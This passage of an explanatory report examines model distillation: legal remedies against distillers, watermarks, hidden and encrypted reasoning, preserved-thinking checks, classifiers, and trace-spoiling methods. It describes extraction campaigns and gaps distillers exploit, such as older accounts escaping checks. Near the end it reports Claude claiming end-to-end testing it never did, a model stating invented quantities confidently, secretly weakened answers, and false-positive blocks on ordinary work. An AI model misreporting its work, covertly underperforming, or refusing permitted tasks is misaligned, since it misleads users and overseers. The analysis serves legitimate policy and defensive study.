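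A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that users own their outputs and can publish them under an open license, and that OpenAI's restrictions don't follow the data. If so, a developer that downloads a public collection of ChatGPT answers hasn't breached OpenAI's terms. Anthropic's terms narrow this gap by forbidding customers to help anyone else try to train a rival model. But that puts the seller of the transcripts in breach, not a buyer such as SenseTime.

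### What a breach is worth

A company suing for breach of contract has to show that the customer accepted the terms and broke them. This could be fairly easy if the customer signed up in its own name and then released a rival model. How much the company could recover depends on its own contract.

Suppose a customer pays an American company $10 million in a year, trains a rival model on the outputs, and costs the company $100 million in lost profits. OpenAI's 2025 agreement generally rules out claims for lost profits, but not when a customer breaks the ban on training rival models. It also caps damages at 12 months' payments, except for willful misconduct. OpenAI could therefore seek the full $100 million if it proved that the breach was deliberate. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap other damages at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, with no exception for distillation. Anthropic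 could therefore recover at most $10 million, and probably less, since the customer has already paid for what it used.

Anthropic could avoid the cap by suing for fraud. California law, which governs both companies' contracts with most customers outside Europe, doesn't let a contract limit liability for fraud or willful injury. The state's Supreme Court confirmed this in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) but left companies free to cap damages for an ordinary breach.

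A distiller could also argue that federal copyright law overrides the clause. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed claims against a company that had scraped public posts from X. The judge reasoned that X was trying to control the copying of material its users owned. OpenAI and Anthropic also give customers ownership of outputs, which lends the argument some support. Their position is still stronger than X's because each customer has a paid agreement with them for a private service.

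### Other legal claims

The table gives a rough judgment of how each claim would fare under American law against three kinds of defendant.

| Claim | Customer using its own name | Developer using false accounts | Buyer of resold transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Strong | Strong if it accepted the terms itself | Weak |
| Copyright | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Trade secrets | Weak | Possible for hidden reasoning | Possible if it knew how the seller got them |
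| Computer access | Weak | Strong after a ban | Weak |
| Fraud | Weak | Strong | Weak |

Copyright is the least promising legal basis. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so most of what a model writes probably has no copyright. OpenAI also transfers any rights it might have to the customer. Anthropic does so only "subject to" the customer's compliance with its terms. Terms.Law's *How do other AI platforms compare?* (2024) takes this to mean that a violation voids the customer's ownership, but Anthropic would then keep only the rights it already had, and it may have had none. Chinese law may be even less helpful. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court treated the person who had prompted an image model as the picture's author, and by that reasoning Alibaba might own some of the answers it collected.

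Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Ordinary model answers fit that definition poorly, because the company sells them to anyone who qualifies, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts class outputs as the customer's confidential information. Federal law also permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. Hidden reasoning fits better, since the company withholds it on purpose and the law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. The scale of collection may also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that using a bot to gather millions of freely available insurance quotes could amount to stealing the database behind them.

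The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main computer-access law, punishes people who enter a system without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information don't violate the act by using it for a forbidden purpose. This rules out most claims under the act against an honest customer that trains a rival model. A developer that returns after a ban is more likely to be liable, because courts have found that a company lacks authorization once the system's owner has clearly revoked it. Damages would still be modest, since the act mainly compensates for costs such as investigating the intrusion and repairing the damage.

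A fraud claim fits the Chinese campaigns best. The model's provider would have to show that the developer lied about who it was, that the lie got the developer an account, and that the provider suffered a loss. American prosecutors could also charge the use of stolen cards as a crime without relying on the terms of use. But a fraud claim concerns how the developer got access, so it wouldn't help against a developer that bought access to GPT models openly through Azure and trained a rival model on the answers.

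### Suing a Chinese developer

An American company would first have to prove who was behind the false accounts. Anthropic's evidence of shared payment methods and matching metadata might persuade a court, but the defendant could demand the logs and question the detection methods. Anthropic would then risk showing other distillers how to evade detection.

The next problem is bringing the developer before a court or arbitrator. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts send most disputes with customers outside Europe to arbitration, normally in San Francisco, though either company can ask a court for an order to stop the misuse. Arbitration has an advantage over a lawsuit because China has joined the New York Convention, a treaty that requires courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, while no treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce American judgments. But a developer that bought access from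 a proxy service can say it never agreed to arbitrate. An award would also be easier to collect from Alibaba, which does business in the United States, than from a company with no assets there.

The American company would also have to show how much the copying cost it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* acknowledges that the public record doesn't yet show how much any particular Chinese developer relies on distillation. A House bill would require the government to investigate this. Without such evidence, a defendant could say that its own reinforcement learning accounts for most of its model's ability.

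A dispute between two legal technology companies may show how courts treat similar clauses. Fastcase sued Alexi in federal court in Washington on November 26, 2025, as Law360's *Legal Publisher Says AI Firm Made Improper Use Of Database* reported. Fastcase says it licensed its case-law database to Alexi only for internal research, and that Alexi used the data to become a direct competitor. Alexi replied that the license was never meant to rule out using the data for Alexi's AI product, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*. Fastcase's claims include breach of contract and theft of trade secrets. Fastcase's task is much easier than Anthropic's would be, because Fastcase knows who the defendant is and negotiated a license with that company.

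American AI companies have so far enforced their terms mostly by closing accounts, as in the mass bans of proxy accounts. OpenAI suspended ByteDance in December 2023 after The Verge reported that ByteDance had used GPT outputs to develop its own model. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms. In February 2026, the day after Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against them. Arbitration is private, so some disputes may never have become public.

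### Watermarks as proof

A watermark could help show that a developer trained a model on a particular company's outputs. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* tested one that consists of a secret trigger and a response to it. Suppose the trigger is "gray heron" and the response is "417". Before the company releases its model's reasoning traces, a second model inserts this pair into one in ten of them. A model trained on these traces learns to give the response when it sees the trigger, so an investigator can later enter "gray heron" into a suspect model and check whether it answers "417".

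The researchers ran 100 trials at each number of questions, testing both student models trained on the marked traces and models not trained on them.

| Student | Detected with 5 questions | Detected with 20 | False alarms with 5 | False alarms with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

An older method, which replaces words with synonyms, also detected the copies. But with 20 questions, its false positive rate was 99–100%, which would make it worthless in court.

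The new watermark was hard to remove. The researchers tried deleting the text around every equals sign, paraphrasing the traces, and using a method designed to scrub watermarks. All three made the student model worse at math and left the watermark detectable. Paraphrasing made it easier to detect.

The false-alarm rates need more testing before anyone relies on them in court. No false alarms in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The trials also used the same three innocent models with different questions, so they provide little evidence about how other innocent models would respond. The student models had at most 8 billion parameters and learned from one teacher by fine-tuning. A Chinese flagship model is hundreds of times larger and learns from many sources, which might dilute the watermark. A developer that uses Claude only as a grader would avoid the watermark,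 because a score out of 10 cannot contain a hidden phrase.

Testing would be easier because Chinese developers release their models' weights. Anthropic could download Kimi's weights and query the model as often as it liked without Moonshot knowing. A positive result would show that marked text had reached the training data, but not how. Moonshot could have collected it through false accounts, bought it from a vendor, or found it in a public dataset. Giving each group of accounts its own trigger could help narrow down the source.

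### Double standards

Critics reply that American AI companies built their own models on other people's work without asking. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle with authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. Lichtenberg puts that at about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. In December 2025, the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, over pirated books, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025). Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft* reports that Sony and Warner Chappell say Anthropic took lyrics and sheet music, partly by scraping websites.

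Anthropic usually answers that it objects to the fraud, not to distillation itself. That answer is weaker here because Anthropic's book settlement also concerned how it had obtained its material, and some distillers at least paid for their text. The comparison also weakens any copyright claim, because Anthropic calls its own training on books fair use and can hardly deny Alibaba the same defense.

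AI companies' contract claims against distillers are less vulnerable to the charge of hypocrisy, since most authors never had an agreement with the companies. Reddit, however, has sued Anthropic, alleging that Anthropic breached its user agreement by scraping its site. If Reddit wins, Anthropic will gain a useful precedent against distillers. These complaints make Anthropic a less sympathetic plaintiff, but they don't make the distillers' conduct lawful, and letting distillers copy Claude would not help the authors.

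### Competition and research

The clauses also restrict competition, since they limit what customers may build. California generally voids contracts that stop people from engaging in a lawful business, but its Supreme Court decided in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that for agreements between businesses, judges should weigh the harm to competition against the reasons for the restriction. A clause against copying a supplier's product would have a reasonable chance of surviving, especially while developers can distill other models. The clauses would be harder to defend if every good model came with the same restriction. Anthropic's ban on all competing products would also be harder to defend than a ban on training rival models.

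Academics and small American developers have more reason to obey the clauses than Chinese developers do, because they sign up in their own names and are easy to sue in American courts. The lack of known lawsuits is somewhat reassuring, but a university's lawyers may still advise against a project that breaks the terms. OpenAI's exception for classifiers doesn't help a researcher who wants to publish the model. An exception for noncommercial research, or for models below a certain size, would remove much of this burden with little loss of protection, since the clause won't stop a developer willing to use stolen cards.

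Researchers can avoid contract terms against distillation by using an open-weight model as the teacher. DeepSeek's license for R1 expressly permits distillation, so American developers' restrictions give careful American researchers a reason to distill from Chinese models.

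## Does hiding a model's reasoning make it harder to copy?

Hiding a model's reasoning makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on summaries of Claude's reasoning scored about 9 points lower on a programming benchmark than one trained on the full text. Anthropic says its newest safeguards have cut the reasoning that distillers collect by 90–99%. Nobody has shown how much this has weakened the distillers' models.

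### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

Suppose a shop buys 14 boxes of 24 pencils and sells 39 pencils, leaving 297. A student model trained only on answers has to multiply and subtract before it writes anything. A student trained on the reasoning first writes "14 × 24 = 336" and then only has to subtract 39. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token, so writing out the steps also lets it do more computing on the problem.

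A reasoning trace also gives the student much more text to learn from. The answer above is a token or two long, while the trace for a hard programming task can run to thousands of tokens. The trace may include the teacher's mistakes and how the teacher detected them, which the final answer leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry group that leading American AI companies founded, calls this kind of reasoning a prime target for distillers.

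The school-math experiment described earlier exaggerates how much training on full reasoning helps. Qwen2.5-1.5B did far better after training on full reasoning than on answers alone, but it could already solve well over half of such problems before the experiment. Training on answers alone taught it to skip reasoning it already knew how to do, and that harm accounts for much of the gap.

### From full traces to summaries

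OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, when it released a preview in September 2024. Users saw a model-written summary, and API customers still paid for the hidden tokens. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason. It also wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of misbehavior without having to train that reasoning to be presentable to users.

Other developers were more open at first. DeepSeek's R1 showed its full reasoning, as did Google's early Gemini reasoning models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May 2025, Google switched to summaries for Gemini 2.5, and Anthropic did the same with the release of Claude 4. According to *Extended thinking*, an AWS guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud, customers who wanted Claude 4's full reasoning had to ask their account team.

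AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that Claude's API sends customers the full reasoning in encrypted form. The customer's software sends this encrypted reasoning, called a thinking block, back with the rest of the conversation, so Claude can continue its earlier reasoning without the customer being able to read it.

Anthropic reported that Alibaba and Moonshot still recovered hidden reasoning at scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign to extract its models' reasoning that had begun by early July 2026.

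### How preserved thinking works

Anthropic responded with a rule it calls preserved thinking. Claude can use a thinking block only if everything that came before it in the conversation is unchanged. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains the check. For a travel company whose booking agent runs on Claude, it would work like this:

1. The company's software sends Claude a system prompt (standing instructions), a list of tools such as flight search, and the traveler's first message.
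2. Claude reasons and replies. The API returns the reply with an encrypted thinking block.
3. When the traveler writes again, the software sends back the whole conversation, including the block, with the new message at the end.
4. The API checks that the system prompt, the tools and the messages before the block are the same as when Claude produced it.
5. If they are, Claude can use its earlier reasoning. If they aren't, the API returns an error.

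Adding a message at the end never causes a mismatch. But if the company adds hotel search to its original list of tools halfway through, the next request fails. Developers can have the API drop the affected blocks instead. Claude then answers without that reasoning, and the API's response lists the dropped blocks. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap because it can greatly increase the number of output tokens, presumably as Claude redoes the missing reasoning.

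The rules differ by model and by the age of the account:

| Claude models | Accounts subject to the check | Can an unlinked account use the block? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All API accounts | No |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Those created on or after August 31, 2026 | No |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Those created on or after August 31, 2026 | Yes, with exceptions |

The check also applies to customers who buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. A distiller with a working older account can therefore avoid the check on four of the six models.

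The last column covers a separate limit, which applies to four of the models. Their thinking blocks work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one, such as another account in the same parent organization. If any other account sends one of these blocks, the API drops it without an error. This keeps a leaked transcript from exposing private information in Claude's reasoning. It also makes it harder for distillers to move saved conversations to new accounts after Anthropic bans the old ones.

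Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 lack this limit, but the exceptions in the table give them some protection. The developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, says the API can drop blocks from another account that is no longer in good standing. Anthropic also restricts which models can read each other's reasoning, partly to keep a stronger model's reasoning away from models with weaker safeguards. For example, Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's thinking blocks.

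Similarly, when a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the protected reasoning that followed it, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

At those rates, a distiller would need 270 times as many attempts to recover the same number of traces. If each attempt cost 5 cents, the average cost per trace would rise from about 9 cents to $25. But the test can include only attacks OpenAI already knows about, and a new method might succeed more often.

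### Classifiers and account limits

American companies also use classifiers, models that label requests or answers as acceptable or suspicious. In February, Anthropic already had classifiers for detecting attempts to collect reasoning. They evidently missed a great deal, since Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has reported, came later.

Anthropic has since built a two-stage classifier with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026) from Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. The first stage of such a system is usually a cheap classifier that screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. If the rate refers to innocent requests, the system wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. The rate doesn't measure how many distillers the system catches, because a classifier that never flagged anything would have a false-positive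 rate of zero.

Anthropic also makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive. It tightens the usage limits of accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and since September 24 it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

In the earlier invented example of a $20 account that sends 300 requests a day, a ban after one day would add 6.7 cents to the cost of each request. A ban after two hours would allow only 25 requests and add 80 cents to each. But Anthropic says only that some bans were this fast, so the average added cost is probably lower.

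### How much does a student lose?

Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic tested how hiding a model's reasoning affects student models trained on its outputs. Anthropic trained the students on outputs from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs. The student trained on full reasoning scored 80.4%, while the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, failing about 44% more tasks.

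The share of the benefit that hiding removed depends on how good the student was beforehand. The table tries three invented starting scores.

| Score before training | Gain from full reasoning | Gain from summaries | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.4 points | 31.8 points | 21% |
| 50% | 30.4 points | 21.8 points | 28% |
| 65% | 15.4 points | 6.8 points | 56% |

In this example, hiding the reasoning reduces the benefit more for a strong student than for a weak one. A leading Chinese developer's model would be a strong student, so the last row is probably the most relevant. Even there, the summaries leave the developer with almost half the gain.

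Distilling from summaries may work fairly well for programming because much of an agent's work remains visible. A customer's computer has to receive Claude's commands and edits to carry them out. A distiller can therefore see which files Claude opened, which tests it ran and what it changed, even when its full reasoning is hidden.

O'Shei reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage for full reasoning. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, first by fine-tuning and then with a small amount of reinforcement learning. Students given the exact reasoning did better than those given high-level summaries.

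*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives much less reason for optimism about hiding reasoning. It argues that researchers usually test a student too early, right after it trains on the teacher's outputs, whereas a real developer would then use reinforcement learning. Some defenses that looked effective failed after this further training. Data that is easy to get from current APIs improved students' reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that recover the full hidden traces did. The paper concludes that a defense probably won't work if it leaks enough information for a distiller to roughly reconstruct the reasoning.

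This is plausible because reinforcement learning only needs the student to succeed occasionally. Suppose one student solves a task 20% of the time and another, trained on poorer data, solves it 5% of the time. In eight attempts, the first has an 83% chance of at least one success to learn from, and the second has a 34% chance. The second student learns more slowly at first, but it can catch up with enough attempts.

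The disagreement may therefore be partly about how much reinforcement learning the student gets. OpenAI used only a little, and more might have closed the gap. A better start also helps more on tasks where each attempt takes a lot of time and computing power. A student can attempt a math problem in minutes, but a long software task can take hours.

Even if reinforcement learning can fully make up for the missing reasoning, hiding the reasoning can still delay copying somewhat, because the extra training uses computing power, which Chinese developers have less of than their American competitors.

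### Spoiling reasoning that stays visible

A company can also show the reasoning but change it so that a student model learns less from it. To succeed, the change has to lower the student's accuracy a lot and the teacher's very little.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this by changing how the teacher picks each token. Normally the teacher picks at random according to its own probabilities. Antidistillation sampling shifts those probabilities toward tokens that would make a student worse if it trained on them:

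P(v) = T(v)^(1/τ) · e^(λ·Δ(v)) / Z

Here T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, and P(v) is the probability after the change. The temperature, τ, controls how random the choice is. Δ(v) estimates how much training on v would harm a student, and λ sets the weight given to that estimate. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When λ is zero, the teacher behaves normally.

Suppose the teacher's next word is "so" with a probability of 60% or "then" with a probability of 40%. If τ and λ are both 1, and Δ is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "then", the probabilities become 36% and 64%. The teacher now usually writes "then", which may make no difference to a reader. A nonsense word with a probability of one in a million would stay below two in a million even if its Δ were +0.5. A mild setting therefore does little harm to the teacher's answers.

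The company can't see the distiller's model, so it estimates Δ with a stand-in, called a proxy student. It makes two slightly altered copies of the proxy. One copy has its parameters moved a small distance ε in the direction that makes it worse at a set of test problems, and the other has them moved the same distance in the opposite direction. Then

Δ(v) ≈ [log S_worse(v) − log S_better(v)] / 2ε

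where S_worse(v) and S_better(v) are the probabilities that the two copies give to v. If the worse copy favors a token more than the better copy does, training on that token tends to push a student in the wrong direction. The company has to run both copies for every token the teacher writes, which costs little if the proxy is much smaller than the teacher.

Savani and colleagues compared this method with raising the temperature, a cruder way to make text less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* reports that when the teacher was equally accurate under both methods, students learned significantly less from the altered reasoning than from the high-temperature text. This was tested on GSM8K and MATH, the two sets of math problems used in the earlier experiments. The teacher had 7 billion parameters. The student had 3 billion and came from a different model family than the proxy,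 so the effect doesn't depend on guessing exactly which model the distiller will train.

Other researchers have tried to produce more natural text or reduce the cost. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* tested a way to spoil reasoning and criticized three earlier methods. The section on contract terms covers the paper's watermark test.

| Method | What it does to the reasoning | Main drawback |
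|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | Shifts each choice of token | Text often becomes unnatural or incoherent at effective settings |
| DOGe | Retrains the teacher's last layer so that its outputs teach students badly | Text is sometimes unnatural, and changing the strength requires retraining |
| PART | Removes the model's talking to itself and puts each conclusion before its supporting step | Limited effect on students |
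| Trace rewriting | Has a second model rewrite each trace | Needs another model to process every trace |
| Product-of-Experts | Combines the teacher with a proxy student as it writes | Students that adapt still recover much of the ability |

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* found that its own method reduced the accuracy of student models (models trained on another model's outputs) by up to 61.3%. The simplest version tells a language model to rewrite the reasoning so that it is less useful for training, while keeping the meaning and the correct answer.

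A more elaborate version searches for better rewriting instructions. The researchers try an instruction, train proxy students on the rewritten reasoning, and measure how far the students' accuracy falls. They give the results to another language model, which proposes new instructions, and repeat. The company does this search in advance, so answering a customer still takes only one rewrite.

In the researchers' tests, the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved, whereas the earlier methods reduced it significantly. The rewriting model may have improved accuracy by correcting some of the teacher's mistakes, since the researchers counted the rewritten answer as the teacher's.

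Product-of-Experts, a method from Allouah and colleagues, uses much less compute than the strongest alternatives and keeps the reasoning more readable. Those alternatives seemed more effective when student models trained on every example equally, but most of that advantage disappeared when training gave more weight to the most useful examples.

### Would spoiled reasoning work against a large developer?

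The antidistillation sampling and trace rewriting experiments used student models with at most 8 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. Some evidence suggests that size alone won't protect a student. Trace rewriting harmed stronger students more, possibly because they were better at learning the corrupted reasoning. PART lowered a 32-billion-parameter student's score on the AIME math competition from 54.2% to 46.9%, a much smaller drop than the largest losses from trace rewriting. Even that student was nearly a hundred times smaller than Kimi.

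A large developer's main advantage is that it can check the data before using it. Incoherent text is easy to filter out. Carefully rewritten reasoning is harder to spot because it reads well and the answers are correct. A programming solution, for example, will still pass its tests. But the developer can train one small model on a sample of the data and another on data from a different source. If the model trained on the sample does worse, the developer can discard the data or buy from someone else.

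Chinese developers appear to notice when a source is bad, as Zhipu's switch away from Claude Fable suggests. Spoiled data can still waste a developer's time and money before it notices. Data spoiled only lightly might escape its checks, but would probably do less damage to the student model.

The developer can also repair the data. It could have another model solve the same problems and keep the steps on which the two agree, or it could rewrite the reasoning in its own model's style. Rewriting may not remove the harm, since paraphrasing failed to remove the watermark in the earlier tests. But as Javaheri and colleagues argue, the developer may need only a good enough starting point for reinforcement learning, not the teacher's original reasoning.

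Spoiling each trace is therefore unlikely to stop a well-funded developer for long. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defenses that act on batches of outputs could work better. For example, a company could look for a group of accounts that together cover every kind of programming task, even if no single request is suspicious.

Hiding the reasoning has a practical advantage over spoiling it, because spoiled reasoning might mislead honest customers. A company could also do both by hiding the full reasoning and spoiling the summaries it shows.

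### What Anthropic's October figures measure

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic published its first estimate of how well its new defenses work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that they have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The two ranges are equivalent, since cuts of 90 and 99 percent leave a tenth and a hundredth of the tokens.

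The figures measure the combined effect of Anthropic's defenses, so they don't isolate the effect of preserved thinking. They also cover only reasoning, which a developer doesn't need if it uses Claude for grading or writing tasks.

Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so it could overestimate how much extraction has fallen even if it counted what it detects perfectly. Distillers have an incentive to look for methods that it misses. Suppose they used to take 100 units of reasoning, all of which Anthropic could see, and now take 5 units that it can see and 20 by a new method that it can't. Anthropic would measure a 95% reduction, but the real reduction would be 75%.

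The range is also wider than it looks. At one end, distillers keep ten times as much reasoning as at the other, and the difference could matter. An earlier estimate put the distinct text that Alibaba collected between May and July at about 151 billion tokens. If all of it had been reasoning, these reductions would have left:

| Reduction | Tokens left | Compared with 4 billion for distilling R1 | Compared with Olmo 3's 20 billion |
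|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15.1 billion | 3.8 times as much | 76% |
| 95% | 7.6 billion | 1.9 times as much | 38% |
| 99% | 1.5 billion | 38% | 8% |

With a 90% reduction, Alibaba could still have collected several times the amount of text that Epoch AI considers enough to distill R1, but it would have fallen well short with a 99% reduction. The real amounts would be smaller, since much of Alibaba's text was not reasoning.

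Alibaba and others can still train on Claude reasoning they collected before the new defenses, though that data will become less valuable as newer models surpass the ones that produced it. The defenses should therefore do more to protect the skills of new Claude models than those of models distillers have already copied.

Anthropic warned in October that distillers would move to less protected models if other developers didn't strengthen their defenses, Wallstreetcn reported. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, describes a combination of training, safeguards, detection and enforcement similar to Anthropic's. That makes switching between the two companies less attractive.

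Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures can't be compared directly. OpenAI's 0.2% is the success rate of attacks in a controlled test, while Anthropic's 90–99% is a reduction in what real distillers collected. A low success rate can still yield a lot of reasoning if distillers make enough attempts, and the amount collected can fall because distillers lose accounts or give up. Neither company has published the more useful comparison, in which researchers would train the same student model on what a distiller could collect before and after the defenses, give it the same reinforcement learning each time, and test it on private tasks.

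## What do anti-distillation safeguards cost users and researchers?

Most customers barely notice the safeguards against distillation. The safeguards mainly hinder researchers who need to read a model's reasoning, and developers whose software edits earlier parts of a conversation or asks the model to write out its thinking. The safeguard that caused the most anger, on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had little to do with distillation. Anthropic planned to weaken Fable's answers to some requests about building AI models without telling users, but dropped the secrecy within two days.

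### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable on June 9, 2026. Its announcement said the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer requests on three subjects instead: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Users would see a notice each time. A fourth subject, the development of frontier language models, appeared only in the original 319-page version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Fable would still answer requests on that subject, but less effectively and without notifying the user.

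An essay posted the next day, *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), reproduces the original wording. Anthropic's examples were building the systems for a model's initial training, connecting many machines to train one model, and designing AI chips. Anthropic said it could weaken an answer by changing the user's prompt before it reached Fable, retraining a small number of parameters, or adding a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity toward a chosen behavior.

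Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Those organizations could still have had up to 30% of their requests affected if together they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or up to 3% if they were heavy users who together sent 1%.

The hidden limits targeted people who wanted to use Claude as an engineer. WinBuzzer, a technology news site, described them as a measure against distillation, but Anthropic had listed distillation separately and made that safeguard visible from the start. In the lag equation, the hidden limits would have reduced a rival's rate of work, whether or not the rival was copying anything.

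*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports objections to the limits themselves as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai said Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked bitterly about Fable becoming "a bit dumb" at the AI part of Alzheimer's research. His example goes beyond the scope Anthropic described, but with hidden limits, nobody outside the company could check what they covered.

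In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert asked why AI research didn't get the same visible fallback as the other subjects. In a statement that Willison (2026) republished, Anthropic answered that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which allowed it to release Fable quickly with very few false positives.

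*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests that attackers would probe the safeguards by automatically trying many versions of a request and building on the ones that get through. They would learn which versions failed if they were notified, but very little from a slightly worse answer. However, the essay calls it puzzling that Anthropic didn't also hide its safeguards against hacking, where a successful attack seems more dangerous.

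Anthropic ended the secrecy on June 10. It apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should be able to see which safeguards apply and why. Opus 4.8 would now visibly take over these requests too, and API customers would get a refusal with a reason.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself, as Engadget pointed out in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. It defended the restriction by saying that its terms forbid building competing models and that foreign adversaries could use Claude to optimize their chips, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called the restriction legitimate but the original approach a serious mistake.

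Making the safeguard visible meant accepting more false positives, as Anthropic warned at the time. One reader of the essay reported that Opus 4.8 took over while Fable was checking the math in a published machine learning paper. The work was good enough, the reader said, that they would have missed the switch without the notice. Anthropic has since put similar checks on Claude Opus 5.5.

### Why hidden changes damage research

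Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 AI engineering tasks, and the model would normally solve 80% of them. A hidden safeguard triggers on 30 tasks and halves the success rate on those. The model then solves 56 of the other 70 tasks and 12 of the 30, for a score of 68%. The researcher might rank it below a rival that scores 75%, even though the model is better without the safeguard. With a visible fallback, the researcher can exclude the 30 tasks and report 56 out of 70, or 80%.

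Safeguards affect benchmark scores. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameters but different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Mythos scored 88.0% and Fable 84.3%. Anthropic attributes Fable's slightly lower scores on certain tests to its safeguards, including the fallback to Opus 4.8. Testers who know about the safeguards can account for this effect.

The problem is worse for a single answer. A researcher who gets faulty training code from a model normally assumes that the model made a mistake, and rewrites the prompt or tries again. If the provider may have weakened the answer on purpose, the researcher can't tell whether the fault was a mistake, and so doesn't know whether either response will help. A large developer could compare the code with other models' output and perhaps learn to recognize weakened answers, but a graduate student probably couldn't.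 The uncertainty therefore does the most harm to people the safeguard wasn't meant for.

Safety researchers had particular reason to worry, because some of them study whether a model might secretly underperform to serve its own goals, and a hidden safeguard would produce the same symptoms. Much of their other work, such as training models to behave safely, also resembles frontier development. The essay describes conversations that day with many friends in the field, almost none of whom could tell whether their projects would trigger the limits, so they were very hesitant to use Fable. Hidden false positives are also hard to fix, because users can't report a block they never see.

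### What hidden reasoning takes away

Hiding a model's reasoning affects many more people than the Fable limits did, though less severely. A customer who sees only the answer has a harder time checking it. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 before its release found that it stated quantities with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or made them up. They could tell the difference only by recalculating the numbers. A full trace might show where a number came from, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect how it reached an answer.

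Developers lose some ability to debug agents when they can't see the full reasoning. Anthropic describes one case in which Claude said it had tested its work from end to end when it hadn't. A developer could discover this from the list of commands Claude ran, but would need the reasoning to learn whether Claude forgot the test, misread an earlier result or knew the claim was false. In *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking* (McCanna), a user warns other developers who might promise an audit trail that Claude Code shows only a summary of the reasoning.

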